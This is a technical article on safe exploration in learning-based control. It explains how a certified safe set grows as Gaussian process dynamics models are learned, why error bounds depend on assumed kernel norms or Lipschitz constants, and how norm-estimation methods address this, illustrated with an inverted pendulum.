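# Safe exploration that enlarges a certified safe set as a dynamics model is learned

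## The problem and the basic loop

Safe exploration is the problem of learning how a machine behaves by operating it, without breaking it. The problem arises when a controller has to run on real hardware, such as a drone or a robot arm, and the engineers have only a rough model of that hardware. Improving the model requires data from the machine itself, but some of the experiments that would provide the data would also wreck the machine. One family of methods starts with a small safe set, made up of a few states that the engineers have good reason to think are safe. The controller collects data there, and the set expands to include states slightly further out each time the data are sufficient to prove mathematically that those states are safe.

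### Why trial and error fails on a machine that can break

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and observing the results. Many of its algorithms provably explore well, but most of the proofs assume ergodicity, which means that every state can be reached from every other state, so the program can recover from any mistake. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argued that most physical systems are not ergodic, giving the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

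The usual test problem is an inverted pendulum: a weight on top of a rod, with a hinge and a motor at the bottom, and the task of keeping the rod upright. Its angle $\theta$ from the vertical obeys

$$ml^2\ddot\theta = m g_0 l\sin\theta - \mu\dot\theta + u,$$

where $m$ is the mass, $l$ the length, $g_0$ the gravitational acceleration, $\mu$ the friction and $u$ the motor's torque. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems with Gaussian Processes*, simulated a pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m, and limited the torque so that it could not recover from a lean of more than 30 degrees. The sine term explains why there is such an angle. Gravity's torque grows with the lean and reaches about 0.37 newton-metres at 30 degrees. If the motor can supply no more than that, a pendulum at rest at 31 degrees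 falls whatever the controller does. A program that tries torques at random will get there sooner or later. In simulation somebody puts the pendulum back up (a reset) and learning goes on; a real robot may be in pieces.

Safety constraints can reduce how much an explorer learns, but exploring without them can reduce it more. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a map of a real 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars. The rover could roll down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Its score was the amount of uncertainty about the terrain it removed (the drop in entropy of the height map). With no safety rule, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. A rover that had to keep a 98% chance of being able to return home scored 7,680, and one that had to keep a 70% chance scored 35,975. At 100%, safe exploration was impossible. These results come from a single patch of terrain, so they are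 little more than an illustration, but they suggest that requiring the last few percent of safety can greatly reduce how much the rover learns.

### The system and its vocabulary

Most of the methods describe the machine in the form that Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use:

$$x_{t+1} = h(x_t,u_t) + g(x_t,u_t).$$

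Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $u_t$ the action. The function $h$ is the known part, usually a model from textbook physics, and $g$ is whatever $h$ gets wrong. The only way to observe $g$ is to bring the machine to some state, take some action, and compare where it went with where $h$ predicted it would go. In the 2016 pendulum simulation the known part was a linear approximation with a mass 0.05 kg too low and no friction at all, so the missing weight, the missing friction and the curvature of the sine all ended up in $g$. (That work uses continuous time and different letters. Other authors call the unknown part a disturbance. The split is the same.)

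The *state* has to contain everything that matters for predicting the next step. For the pendulum, that means the angle and the angular velocity, because a lean of 20 degrees is harmless if the rod is swinging back but may lead to a fall if it is swinging outward. The *action* is the torque. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, for example "push back in proportion to the lean and the speed". Once the policy is fixed, the pendulum's future depends only on its starting state, so we can ask which starting states end well.

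"Ending well" has two useful meanings. An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system never leaves under the given policy. A pendulum that rocks forever between 8 degrees left and 8 degrees right stays in one, though it never comes to rest. Because $g$ is uncertain, the proofs need a *robust* invariant set, which the system cannot leave under any dynamics still considered possible. The *region of attraction* meets a stricter condition, because the policy brings the pendulum back to the upright position from every state in it. This region depends on the policy as well as the pendulum, so a weaker controller has a smaller one.

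Checking a region of attraction directly would require following every trajectory forever. A *Lyapunov function* makes this unnecessary. It is a function $v$ of the state that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory in the region where it proves stability. For their pendulum, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a quadratic function of angle and velocity that comes with a standard linear controller. Its *level sets*, the states with $v(x)\le c$, are nested ellipses around the upright position. If $v$ decreases at every state of an ellipse except the upright position itself, the pendulum can only move to smaller and smaller ellipses, so checking one step from each state is enough to determine its long-term behavior.

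A *backup policy* is a controller known to keep the system safe from any state in the certified safe set, the set of states that can be proved safe using the current model and its error bounds. For the pendulum, this can be the stabilising controller. Exploration briefly overrides the backup policy to try an unusual torque, then returns control to it.

Moldovan and Abbeel built a small example in which the same state lies on the path of both a safe policy and an unsafe one, and concluded that only policies, not states, can be safe. Later work largely accepts this. When Berkenkamp and colleagues call a state safe, they mean safe under a stated policy, which is why every certified set in this field comes with a controller.

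### The loop

With those terms in place, the method is a loop of five steps.

1. Fit the dynamics model to the data collected so far, together with an error bound at every state and action. Most authors use a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model that returns a prediction and a standard deviation for each input; a multiple of the standard deviation serves as the bound.
2. Certify a set. Find the largest set of states that is safe for every dynamics function within the bounds. For the pendulum, this is the largest ellipse in which $v$ falls even in the worst case.
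3. Choose a measurement inside that set, typically where the model is least certain.
4. Take the measurement with the backup policy ready. Bring the pendulum to the chosen state, apply the chosen torque, record where it goes, and let the backup policy take over before it can leave the set.
5. Refit the model and certify again. Where the new data have narrowed the bounds, the worst case is milder, and the ellipse can grow.

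In the 2016 simulation, the loop began with a region of leans up to 5 degrees and speeds up to 10 degrees per second. After 100 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond this initial region and still lay inside the true region of attraction. Berkenkamp and colleagues also computed the region given by the uncorrected prior model. That region was larger than the true one and included states from which the pendulum falls.

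Step 2 needs the worst case, even though the model's best guess is much easier to compute with. In the Mars simulation, Moldovan and Abbeel tested the easier method by imposing the 98% return requirement on the average of all the terrains the rover considered possible. The rover did as badly as with no requirement. An average terrain may offer a way back that doesn't exist in any of the terrains being averaged.

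Step 4 also requires a way to bring the system to any chosen state in the certified set without leaving the set. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume in both papers that such a method exists, but acknowledge that parts of the set may be unreachable in practice. For example, a pendulum cannot simply be placed at 9 degrees with a given velocity, but has to swing to that state.

The safe set does not have to grow at every pass. In *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014) recompute the set only after each batch of data, because the computation is slow. A new batch may shrink the set if it shows that the earlier model was too optimistic. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) prevent such shrinking in their theory by intersecting each new error bound with all earlier ones, so that a state once certified stays certified. This is harmless if the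 bounds are correct, but a mistake in an early bound carries over into all later ones.

### Why the loop needs a regular system and a safe place to start

Suppose the pendulum has visited a thousand states with leans of up to 8 degrees, and the model fits all of them. By themselves, these data imply nothing about 8.1 degrees. A discontinuous function can agree with every measurement and take any value just outside them, so the worst case there is always failure and the certified set never grows. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) studied a simpler problem without dynamics in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, and called the task "hopeless" unless something is assumed about the unknown function.

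The usual remedy is a limit on how fast the function can change, known as Lipschitz continuity:

$$\|g(z)-g(z')\| \le L\,\|z-z'\|,$$

where $z$ stands for a state and an action together and $L$ is a known constant. A made-up example shows how it extends a certificate. Say the data prove that at 8 degrees $v$ falls by at least 0.06 per step, and that continuity lets this fall change by at most 0.02 per degree. Then $v$ must also fall at every lean short of 11 degrees. The controller can now measure at 10 degrees and repeat the argument from there. If the limit were 0.06 per degree, the same data would reach only to 9. So the constant decides how quickly the set grows as well as whether the proof holds, and a cautious engineer who picks a large one pays for it in measurements.

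Two measurements that differ by more than $L$ allows show that the chosen constant is too small, but no finite number of measurements can confirm that it is large enough. The same is true of the additional assumption in GP methods, a known upper limit on the RKHS norm (a measure of how rough the function is relative to the chosen statistical model). Exploration is therefore guaranteed to be safe with the stated probability only if the machine is as regular as assumed. This seems reasonable for a smoothly swinging rod, but much less so for a walking robot, whose feet hit the floor and change speed almost instantly.

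The loop also requires an initial safe set, $S_0$. Without one, it could not make its first measurement, because before there are any data the error bounds are wide everywhere and no action passes the test in step 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) suggest designing the first controller on the prior model $h$, reasoning that most models are accurate near the normal operating point and get worse further away. According to their 2016 paper, this is guaranteed to work if the prior model is stable at the target and the slope of $g$ is zero there. Their pendulum does not meet that condition, because a wrong mass changes the effect of every torque, however small the lean. They instead assumed that the 5-degree region was safe, which was a mild assumption and true in the simulation.

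The choice of $S_0$ also limits where the safe set can grow. The set expands from safe states to their neighbours, so it cannot reach a safe region separated from $S_0$ by an unsafe gap. Sui and colleagues therefore compare their algorithm with the best result reachable from $S_0$, rather than the best result overall.

### Staying inside, or leaving with a way back

A certified set can restrict exploration in two ways. The stricter rule is never to leave the set. If the certified ellipse extends to 10 degrees, each exploratory torque must keep the pendulum inside the ellipse at the next step, for every dynamics function within the bounds. Akametalu and colleagues use a version of this rule that interferes very little. It allows any action in the interior of the set and applies the safe action at the boundary.

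The looser rule lets the pendulum swing out to 12 degrees, provided the controller already has a plan that brings it back. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) apply this rule with a controller that plans several steps ahead and requires the plan to end in a known safe set. In the workshop slides *Safe model-based learning for robot control*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2018) draw two trajectories that share a first step, one toward informative states and one back to safety. Leaving the safe set provides data from outside it, but the error bounds then have to hold over a whole chain of predictions. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig also acknowledge that the size of the safe set still limits how far out the system can go.

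The looser rule's "way back" must be a single return plan that works for every dynamics function still considered possible. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a robot that could step to a new place from which the return route is either the upper path or the lower one, each with probability one half. A way back exists in both cases, but the step is still risky because the robot does not know which path to take and no single plan works in both cases.

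### Origins

The ideas behind this approach came from separate fields within a few years. Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety as the ability to return, for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states with some probability. They also proved that finding all the safe policies is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so they used a cautious approximation. In 2014 Akametalu and colleagues brought GPs into reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can be kept safe, and replaced fixed worst-case disturbances with learned ones. In 2015 Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for safe Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best setting of something (their cases included electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords) without trying any below a safety threshold. Because a trial there does not move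 the system to a new state, they could prove how far the safe set would grow. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to deterministic systems with finitely many states, where the agent does move and must be able to return. The 2016 pendulum paper then combined GP learning and safe Bayesian optimisation with the older Lyapunov methods for computing regions of attraction, and a year later Berkenkamp and colleagues let the policy change as well. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, still criticise existing predictive controllers based on GPs as either approximate, and so without guarantees, or overly conservative.

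## Error bounds on the learned dynamics

The proof of safety assumes that the true dynamics stay within the learned model's error bound. If they fall outside it at even one state the pendulum passes through, the proof no longer applies to that pendulum. With a Gaussian process (GP), the hard part is choosing the confidence scaling $\beta$, which multiplies the standard deviation to give the bound.

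### What a Gaussian process predicts

A GP starts from a *kernel*, a function $k(z,z')$ that sets how similar the unknown function's values at two inputs are expected to be. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, $k(z,z')=\exp(-\|z-z'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, where the *length scale* $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which values stay similar. Matérn kernels, also common, allow rougher functions.

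Suppose the controller has taken $n$ measurements of $g$, the error of the prior model, each with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and has listed them in a vector $y_n$. The GP's prediction of $g$ at a new input $z$, and the variance of that prediction, are

$$\mu_n(z)=k_n(z)^{\top}(K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y_n,$$

$$\sigma_n^2(z)=k(z,z)-k_n(z)^{\top}(K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_n(z).$$

The vector $k_n(z)$ holds the kernel values between $z$ and the measured inputs, and the matrix $K_n$ holds the kernel values among the measured inputs.

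The mean is a weighted sum of the measured errors. Nearby measurements get large weights, and the inverse matrix keeps ten measurements at almost the same place from counting as ten separate pieces of evidence. Far from all data, the weights drop to zero, so the prediction is that of the prior model. The variance is its value before any data, $k(z,z)$, minus the part explained by the measurements.

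For example, with a squared exponential kernel, noise of 0.1 and one measured error of 0.4, the GP predicts 0.396 at the measured input, and its standard deviation there drops from 1 to 0.10. One length scale away, it predicts 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.80. Three length scales away, the measurement has almost no effect.

The variance depends on where the controller measured but not on the measured values $y_n$. The controller can therefore compute in advance how much a measurement would reduce its uncertainty. However, a very surprising result leaves the standard deviation as small as an expected one would, so the GP's standard deviation does not show when the kernel is wrong.

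A pendulum's next state has two components, and other machines have many more. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) model all the components with a single GP that takes the component's index as an extra input. Each step of a machine with $q$ state components therefore yields $q$ measurements.

### The condition behind the certificates

The safety proofs rest on the following condition. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

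$$|g(z)-\mu_n(z)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(z)\quad\text{for all inputs } z \text{ and all } n \text{ jointly.}$$

For several components, the left side becomes the sum of the errors. The bound must hold at all inputs because the Lyapunov argument covers every state in an ellipse, including those the controller has never measured. It must hold at all times because the controller computes a new certificate after every measurement and uses the earlier measurements to choose the next one.

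The probability is over the measurement noise, because the pendulum's dynamics are fixed, though unknown. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and we repeated the entire learning run many times on the same pendulum, at most one run in a hundred would contain a state and time at which the bound fails. This guarantee is much stronger than a 99% chance that the bound holds at each state separately.

Nothing in the condition is specific to GPs. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that any well-calibrated model would suffice for safety, and that they need the GP only to prove how far the safe set will grow. In practice, GPs are the most common choice because theorems supply a $\beta_n$ for them.

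### What goes into the scaling

The 2017 paper uses

$$\beta_n=B+4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of $g$ in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that the kernel can build. The norm measures how rough $g$ is relative to the kernel. A function in this space is a sum of kernel bumps, $g(z)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(z_i,z)$, and its norm is $\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(z_i,z_j)}$. For example, under the squared exponential kernel, a function that takes the value 1 at one input and −1 at another has a norm of at least about 1.4 if the inputs are three length scales apart, 4.1 at half a length scale, and 20 at a tenth. The norm grows because the function must change more steeply between the same two values. A limit on the norm therefore limits how fast $g$ can change, and Berkenkamp and colleagues derive a Lipschitz constant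 from it in their 2016 paper.

The noise level $\sigma$ multiplies the rest of the formula. The theorem requires only that the noise be *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any zero-mean noise that stays between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ qualifies.

The information capacity $\gamma_n$ is the most information, in nats, that $n$ measurements could provide about $g$. If the standard deviation at a point is 1, one measurement there with noise 0.1 provides about 2.3 nats. A second measurement at the same point adds only 0.3, because little is left to learn there. For the usual kernels, $\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. This slower growth is essential because $\beta_n$ rises with every measurement, and the bounds can tighten only if $\sigma_n$ falls faster.

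Finally, $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. With $B=1$, $\gamma_n=20$ and $\delta=0.01$, the square root is about 5.06. The scaling is then about 3.0 for noise of 0.1 and about 11.1 for noise of 0.5. At the lower noise level, reducing $\delta$ to 0.0001 raises the scaling only to 3.2, while doubling $B$ instead raises it to 4.0.

There is a catch in the low-noise figure. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, restate the theorem behind this formula with $\sqrt2$ in place of the 4, which tightens the bound, but also with a condition that the 2017 lemma omits: the noise variance that the engineer enters into the GP equations must be at least 1. For smaller values they give a version that a computer can evaluate from the data,

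$$\beta_n=B+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I+K_n/\lambda\right)+2\ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance entered. An engineer who enters the true variance, $\lambda=\sigma^2$, finds that the noise level in front cancels. If the data carry 20 nats of information, $\beta_n$ is then about 8.0, whether the noise is 0.1 or 0.5. So the 3.0 is a fair illustration of how the terms combine, but it would be a risky number to use on a machine.

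### Why experiments use a scaling of two

Older versions of the theorem gave much looser bounds. In the 2016 pendulum paper, the factor in front of the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2B+300\,\gamma_n\ln^3(n/\delta)}$. With the same values as above and 100 measurements, this factor exceeds 2,000, which makes the error bars too wide to certify anything with a realistic amount of data.

Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore fixed the factor at 2 in both their 2016 and 2017 pendulum simulations. Fiedler and colleagues found fixed values of 2, 3 and 4 in other work on safe Bayesian optimisation and robot learning, and they list a 2019 paper by Koller and colleagues among the implementations that replaced the theoretical bound with a heuristic. To their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had done so.

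If $g$ is a random draw from the GP, as the 2016 paper treats it in the experiment, a factor of 2 means that the true value at any one state lies within two standard deviations of the mean with about 95% probability. The 2017 paper accordingly describes the result as a condition that holds with high probability at each state, rather than jointly over the state space.

The theorems require the joint version, and the difference is large. For 100 states far enough apart that their errors are almost independent, the chance that all 100 true values lie inside their intervals is about 1%. This rises to about 10% if we count only errors in the dangerous direction, since the others don't threaten safety. In practice, errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so the true probability is higher, but it isn't guaranteed to be close to 99%.

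For a fixed function of known roughness, a factor of 2 has even less support. The scaling in the theorems is never smaller than $B$, so none of them can justify a factor of 2 unless the norm is below 2. The simulated pendulums stayed safe in a few runs, but the theorems in the same papers do not account for that result. This does not show that the pendulums were in danger.

### Why the set of possible models shrinks

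After $n$ measurements, a function is still possible if it lies within every bound computed so far. Let $M_n$ be the set of all such functions. A new measurement adds one more bound to satisfy, so it can remove functions from the set but cannot add any:

$$M_{n+1}\subseteq M_n.$$

A state that is safe under every function in $M_n$ is therefore also safe under every function in $M_{n+1}$, so the controller does not need to check it again.

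A certified state is sure to keep its certificate only because the controller intersects each new bound with the old ones. The latest bound alone can be worse than earlier ones, because new data move the mean and $\beta_n$ rises. Suppose a quantity must stay below 0.85, its interval was 0.2 to 0.8 yesterday, and today's data give 0.3 to 0.9. The state would lose its certificate on today's interval alone, but the intersection of the two intervals is 0.3 to 0.8, so the state remains certified. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) also start the intervals for states in the initial safe set at values that already satisfy the safety condition, so no later measurement can revoke those states' certificates.

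Intersecting intervals is valid only under the joint condition. If all the bounds hold together with probability $1-\delta$, their intersection holds with the same probability. If each bound separately has a 5% chance of being wrong, the risk of error grows with every intersection, so intersecting intervals built with a factor of 2 is a bad idea. An error is detectable when two intervals for the same quantity do not overlap. At least one of them must then be wrong, and the controller has reason to stop.

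### What changes when the system drifts

All of this assumes that $g$ does not change over time. If a motor warms up, a bearing wears or a drone picks up a load, the old measurements may no longer describe the current dynamics. The intersection can then exclude the new dynamics while the standard deviation remains small, because the variance formula does not depend on when the controller made each measurement. States certified earlier stay certified even if they are no longer safe.

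Time-varying versions of safe optimisation handle drifting dynamics by making time an input to the model. The kernel then treats measurements as less closely related the further apart in time they were taken, so old data loses influence and the uncertainty grows again. A proof also needs a limit on how fast the dynamics drift. If a value can change by at most 0.01 per minute, an interval of 0.3 to 0.5 widens to 0.0 to 0.8 after half an hour without new data. The controller may intersect a new interval with this widened one, but not with the original.

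If the dynamics drift over time, certificates expire and the safe set can shrink. The controller must use some of its measurements to re-certify states it had already certified, which leaves fewer for expanding the set. The initial safe set must also remain safe for as long as the machine runs. The drift limit is another constant that the engineer must supply but cannot confirm from data.

### Nobody knows the norm

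The main criticism of these methods applies even to machines that do not drift. The theorems require a kernel that suits the unknown function and a number $B$ that bounds the function's RKHS norm, and an engineer has neither. Data sheets do not list $B$, because it is not a physical quantity. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of writing the RKHS norm, such as the limit of fits to more and more points or a kind of energy that increases with rapid oscillation. They found none that lets an engineer derive an upper bound on the norm from realistic knowledge about a machine.

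Data alone cannot determine $B$, the upper bound on the true function's norm. The norm of the smoothest function that passes through all the measurements can be calculated exactly, but it is only a lower limit on the true norm, because the true function may oscillate between the measured points. $B$ also cannot be tuned by trial and error, because the guarantee has to hold from the first experiment.

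To test how much a wrong value matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random one-dimensional functions with a norm of exactly 10. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 measurements per run and a target failure probability of 1%. The table gives percentages; a violation is a run in which SafeOpt tried an unsafe input.

| Setting of SafeOpt | Runs that never started exploring | Violations, all functions | Violations, worst function | Final performance |
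|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling fixed at 2 | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
| Computed scaling, $B=2.5$ (too low) | 3.16 | 0.859 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| Computed scaling, $B=10$ (correct) | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| Computed scaling, $B=20$ (too high) | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |

The 28.62% figure is for the worst of the 100 functions. The average is below 4%, and for $B=2.5$ it is within the promised 1%. But a low average does not satisfy the guarantee, which applies to each function separately. Someone who owns one machine has no way of knowing whether theirs is the bad case.

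In the bottom rows, $B$ is either the true norm or twice that. With the true norm, there were no violations in a million runs, but in almost a third of them the error bars were too wide for the algorithm to certify a single new input. With twice the true norm, this happened in two thirds of the runs. So an engineer can't just pick a huge $B$ for safety. These functions are all one-dimensional and have no dynamics. The bounds for dynamics models come from the same theorems, but the failure rates could be quite different.

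In a separate test of the factor of 2, Fiedler and colleagues drew 10,000 data sets of 100 points for each of 100 functions and checked whether the whole function lay inside the error band. On average, part of the function lay outside the band in 27% of the data sets. The failure rate varied widely between functions (standard deviation 39 percentage points), so the band almost always failed for some and almost never for others. The data covered only a quarter of the range over which they checked the band. Far from any data the band is plus or minus 2, which a function of norm 10 can easily exceed. The test is still reasonable, because a safe explorer always works at the edge of its data.

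A wrong kernel causes similar problems. When the assumed length scale was four times too long, the GP modelled the function as much smoother than it was and underestimated the uncertainty between measurements. Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, since the worst function's rate can't be below the average, but both are far above 1%. A wrong length scale also changes the meaning of $B$. In the earlier example, the function that goes from 1 to −1 over three length scales has a norm of 1.4; with a kernel four times as wide, any function making the same change has a norm of at least 2.9. Some functions are no longer in the kernel's space, so no finite $B$ is correct for them. Modelling a Matérn function with a squared exponential kernel of the right length scale made no visible difference to performance,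 so the length scale seems to matter more than the kernel family.

### Replacing the norm with a Lipschitz constant

The computable formula for $\beta_n$ removes one excuse for the factor of 2, but it still contains $B$. Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose to take the GP out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), certifies an input $x$ if some earlier measurement $y$ at an input $x'$ satisfies

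$$y-E-L\,d(x',x)\ge s,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible noise, $L$ the Lipschitz constant, $d$ the distance and $s$ the safety threshold. The proof takes one line. The true value at $x'$ is at least $y-E$, and between $x'$ and $x$ it can fall by at most $L$ times the distance. With a measurement of 0.9, noise of at most 0.1, $L=2$ and a threshold of 0.2, every input within 0.3 is safe. This is certain, not merely probable, as long as $L$ and $E$ are correct.

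The GP still decides where to measure next. If the GP is wrong, the algorithm wastes measurements but stays safe, so the engineer can tune $\beta$ and the kernel freely, even during the run. In the experiment above, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.90%, better than SafeOpt with the correct norm.

These results depend on a good value of $L$. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the true function and added 10%, which is impossible for an unknown machine. SafeOpt received the same constant, so the comparison was fair. They argue that engineers can interpret a Lipschitz constant because it limits how sensitive the output is to the input, and control engineers have long worked with such limits. This makes a value of $L$ easier to judge than a bound on the RKHS norm, but no easier to prove. Estimating $L$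 from measurements brings back the original difficulty, because those measurements must already be safe. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof of how far the safe set will grow, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it sometimes fails to explore properly, although they did not encounter such a case.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, still use a bound $B$ on the norm but estimate it from data. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that match the measurements so far, up to noise, and differ elsewhere. It computes their norms, discards a limited number of the largest, and sets $B$ to the largest that remains. A neural network provides another estimate that can only increase $B$, and the guarantee does not depend on it.

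With the settings used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that $B$ is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. Combined with the 99% probability for the error bounds, this gives a probability of safety of about 89%, well below the 99% that SafeOpt guarantees when it is given the correct norm.

The experimental results were better than the theorem requires. Across 200 test functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimated norm was too low for only two. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt sampled unsafe inputs when given a norm of 1 and missed the optimum when given 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. It also stayed safe on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged walker, and in 30 trials on a real rotating pendulum.

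The theorem, however, assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody knows the true function's distribution in practice, and that their random functions amount to a prior belief about the machine. The engineer no longer guesses $B$ but still chooses how many kernel bumps the random functions have and how tall they may be, and these choices largely determine the norms while data are scarce. In the experiments, each random function on the full domain had 500 bumps, mostly with heights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Before any data constrain them, such functions have a typical norm of about 13. The 200 test functions all had norms of 10 or less, so overestimating them was not very hard.

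A second idea in the same paper, which may prove more durable, is to also estimate separate norms for small regions around the data, because a function is often roughest in places the controller will never visit. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system $x_{k+1}=ax_k$, which converges for $a=0.9999$ and diverges for $a=1.0001$, so a long-run performance score changes abruptly between the two. Regional norms matter most when the algorithm learns such a score. They matter less for a dynamics model, which predicts one step at a time, because the two systems are almost identical over one step.

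Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give norm estimation a firmer mathematical basis. They fit the smoothest function through the points of successively finer grids. The norm of the fit rises towards the true norm, and for Matérn and similar kernels they prove how the gap shrinks with the grid spacing, provided that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. They estimate the true norm by fitting a curve to these norms and extending it to zero spacing. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ with the roughest Matérn kernel, the true norm is 4.49880, and the two versions of the method returned 4.49859 and 4.49873. Wenzel and colleagues state that the second version always gave an upper bound in their tests, but here it was slightly too low. A small safety margin would cover the error. However, the theorem describes the limit,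 so any calculation with finitely many points is partly heuristic, as they acknowledge.

Wenzel and colleagues' method needs noise-free values on a dense grid, with up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two, and every point must be safe to evaluate. That suits their application, in which they approximate the control law of a simulated chemical reactor. The control law is a computer program, so they can evaluate it anywhere without risk, and the resulting error bound held at all 10,000 points they checked. A robot exploring its own dynamics has only noisy measurements from the part of the state space it has already certified. Wenzel and colleagues name noisy and restricted measurements as future work, so for now a system exploring unknown dynamics still has to assume a norm, a Lipschitz constant or a distribution of plausible functions before its first experiment.

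## Growing a region of attraction under a fixed controller

An error bound on the dynamics is not yet a statement about which states are safe. In 2016 Berkenkamp and colleagues showed how to get from one to the other in the simplest case, where the controller never changes and only the estimate of its safe region does. The engineer supplies a policy designed on the prior model, together with a Lyapunov function $V$. Under that policy the state determines the action, so the system obeys

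$$\dot x=h(x)+g(x),$$

with $h$ known and $g$ learned from data. The algorithm looks for the largest level set of $V$ from which the policy brings the system to the target, whatever $g$ the error bounds still allow.

The method also assumes that $g$ is zero at the target, so that the real system can rest there. A motor that always pulls to one side would violate this assumption, because the pendulum would settle slightly off the vertical. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in such a case one could still hope to prove that the state stays bounded, but not that it reaches the target.

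### Bounding how fast V falls

For a one-dimensional state, the chain rule gives the rate of change of $V$ along a trajectory:

$$\dot V(x)=V'(x)\,\bigl(h(x)+g(x)\bigr).$$

The only uncertain quantity here is $g$, and it appears multiplied by a known number and added to another. These operations turn a Gaussian variable into another Gaussian variable, so the GP for $g$ immediately yields a GP for $\dot V$. Its mean is $V'(x)(h(x)+\mu_n(x))$ and its standard deviation is $|V'(x)|\,\sigma_n(x)$. With the confidence scaling $\beta_n$ from the previous section, the upper bound on $\dot V$ is

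$$u_n(x)=V'(x)\bigl(h(x)+\mu_n(x)\bigr)+\beta_n\,|V'(x)|\,\sigma_n(x).$$

If $u_n(x)$ is negative, $V$ decreases at $x$ for every dynamics function within the bounds. The same model error matters more where $V$ is steep, because a small displacement of the state there changes $V$ by more.

This calculation is this simple only because time is continuous. In discrete time, the calculation requires $V$ at the next state, which is usually a nonlinear function of $g$ and therefore no longer Gaussian. In their 2017 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues instead evaluate $V$ at the predicted next state and add or subtract $\beta_n\sigma_n$ times the Lipschitz constant of $V$. That interval is wider than necessary because it treats an error along a level set as if it were in the direction in which $V$ increases fastest. However, the discrete version needs only measurements of the state, while the continuous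 version needs $\dot x$, which a real machine would have to estimate from successive noisy positions.

### From grid points to a whole region

A computer can evaluate $u_n$ at any single state, but a level set contains infinitely many. The algorithm therefore evaluates it on a grid fine enough that every state $x$ has a grid point $\bar x$ within $\tau/2$. Suppose that $\dot V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

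$$\dot V(x)\le\dot V(\bar x)+L\,|x-\bar x|\le u_n(\bar x)+\tfrac12L\tau.$$

The algorithm accepts a grid point $\bar x$ only if $u_n(\bar x)<-L\tau$. By the inequality, $V$ then decreases at every state whose nearest grid point is $\bar x$, even though the algorithm evaluates only $\bar x$ itself.

The margin is twice what the inequality requires, which helps at the edge of a level set. The grid point nearest to a state there may lie just outside the set, where the algorithm does not check it. In one dimension, the next grid point inward is at most $\tau$ away, so a margin of $L\tau$ is enough.

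The constant $L$ comes from the two factors of $\dot V$. With $F=h+g$ for the complete dynamics,

$$|\dot V(x)-\dot V(x')|\le|F(x)|\,|V'(x)-V'(x')|+|V'(x')|\,|F(x)-F(x')|.$$

$L$ is the largest possible speed times the Lipschitz constant of $V'$, plus the steepest slope of $V$ times the Lipschitz constant of $F$. The engineer can compute the parts that involve only $V$ and $h$. The limits on the size and slope of $g$ follow from the assumed bound $B$ on its RKHS norm. If $B$ is too low, the proof uses error bars that are too narrow and a margin between grid points that is too small.

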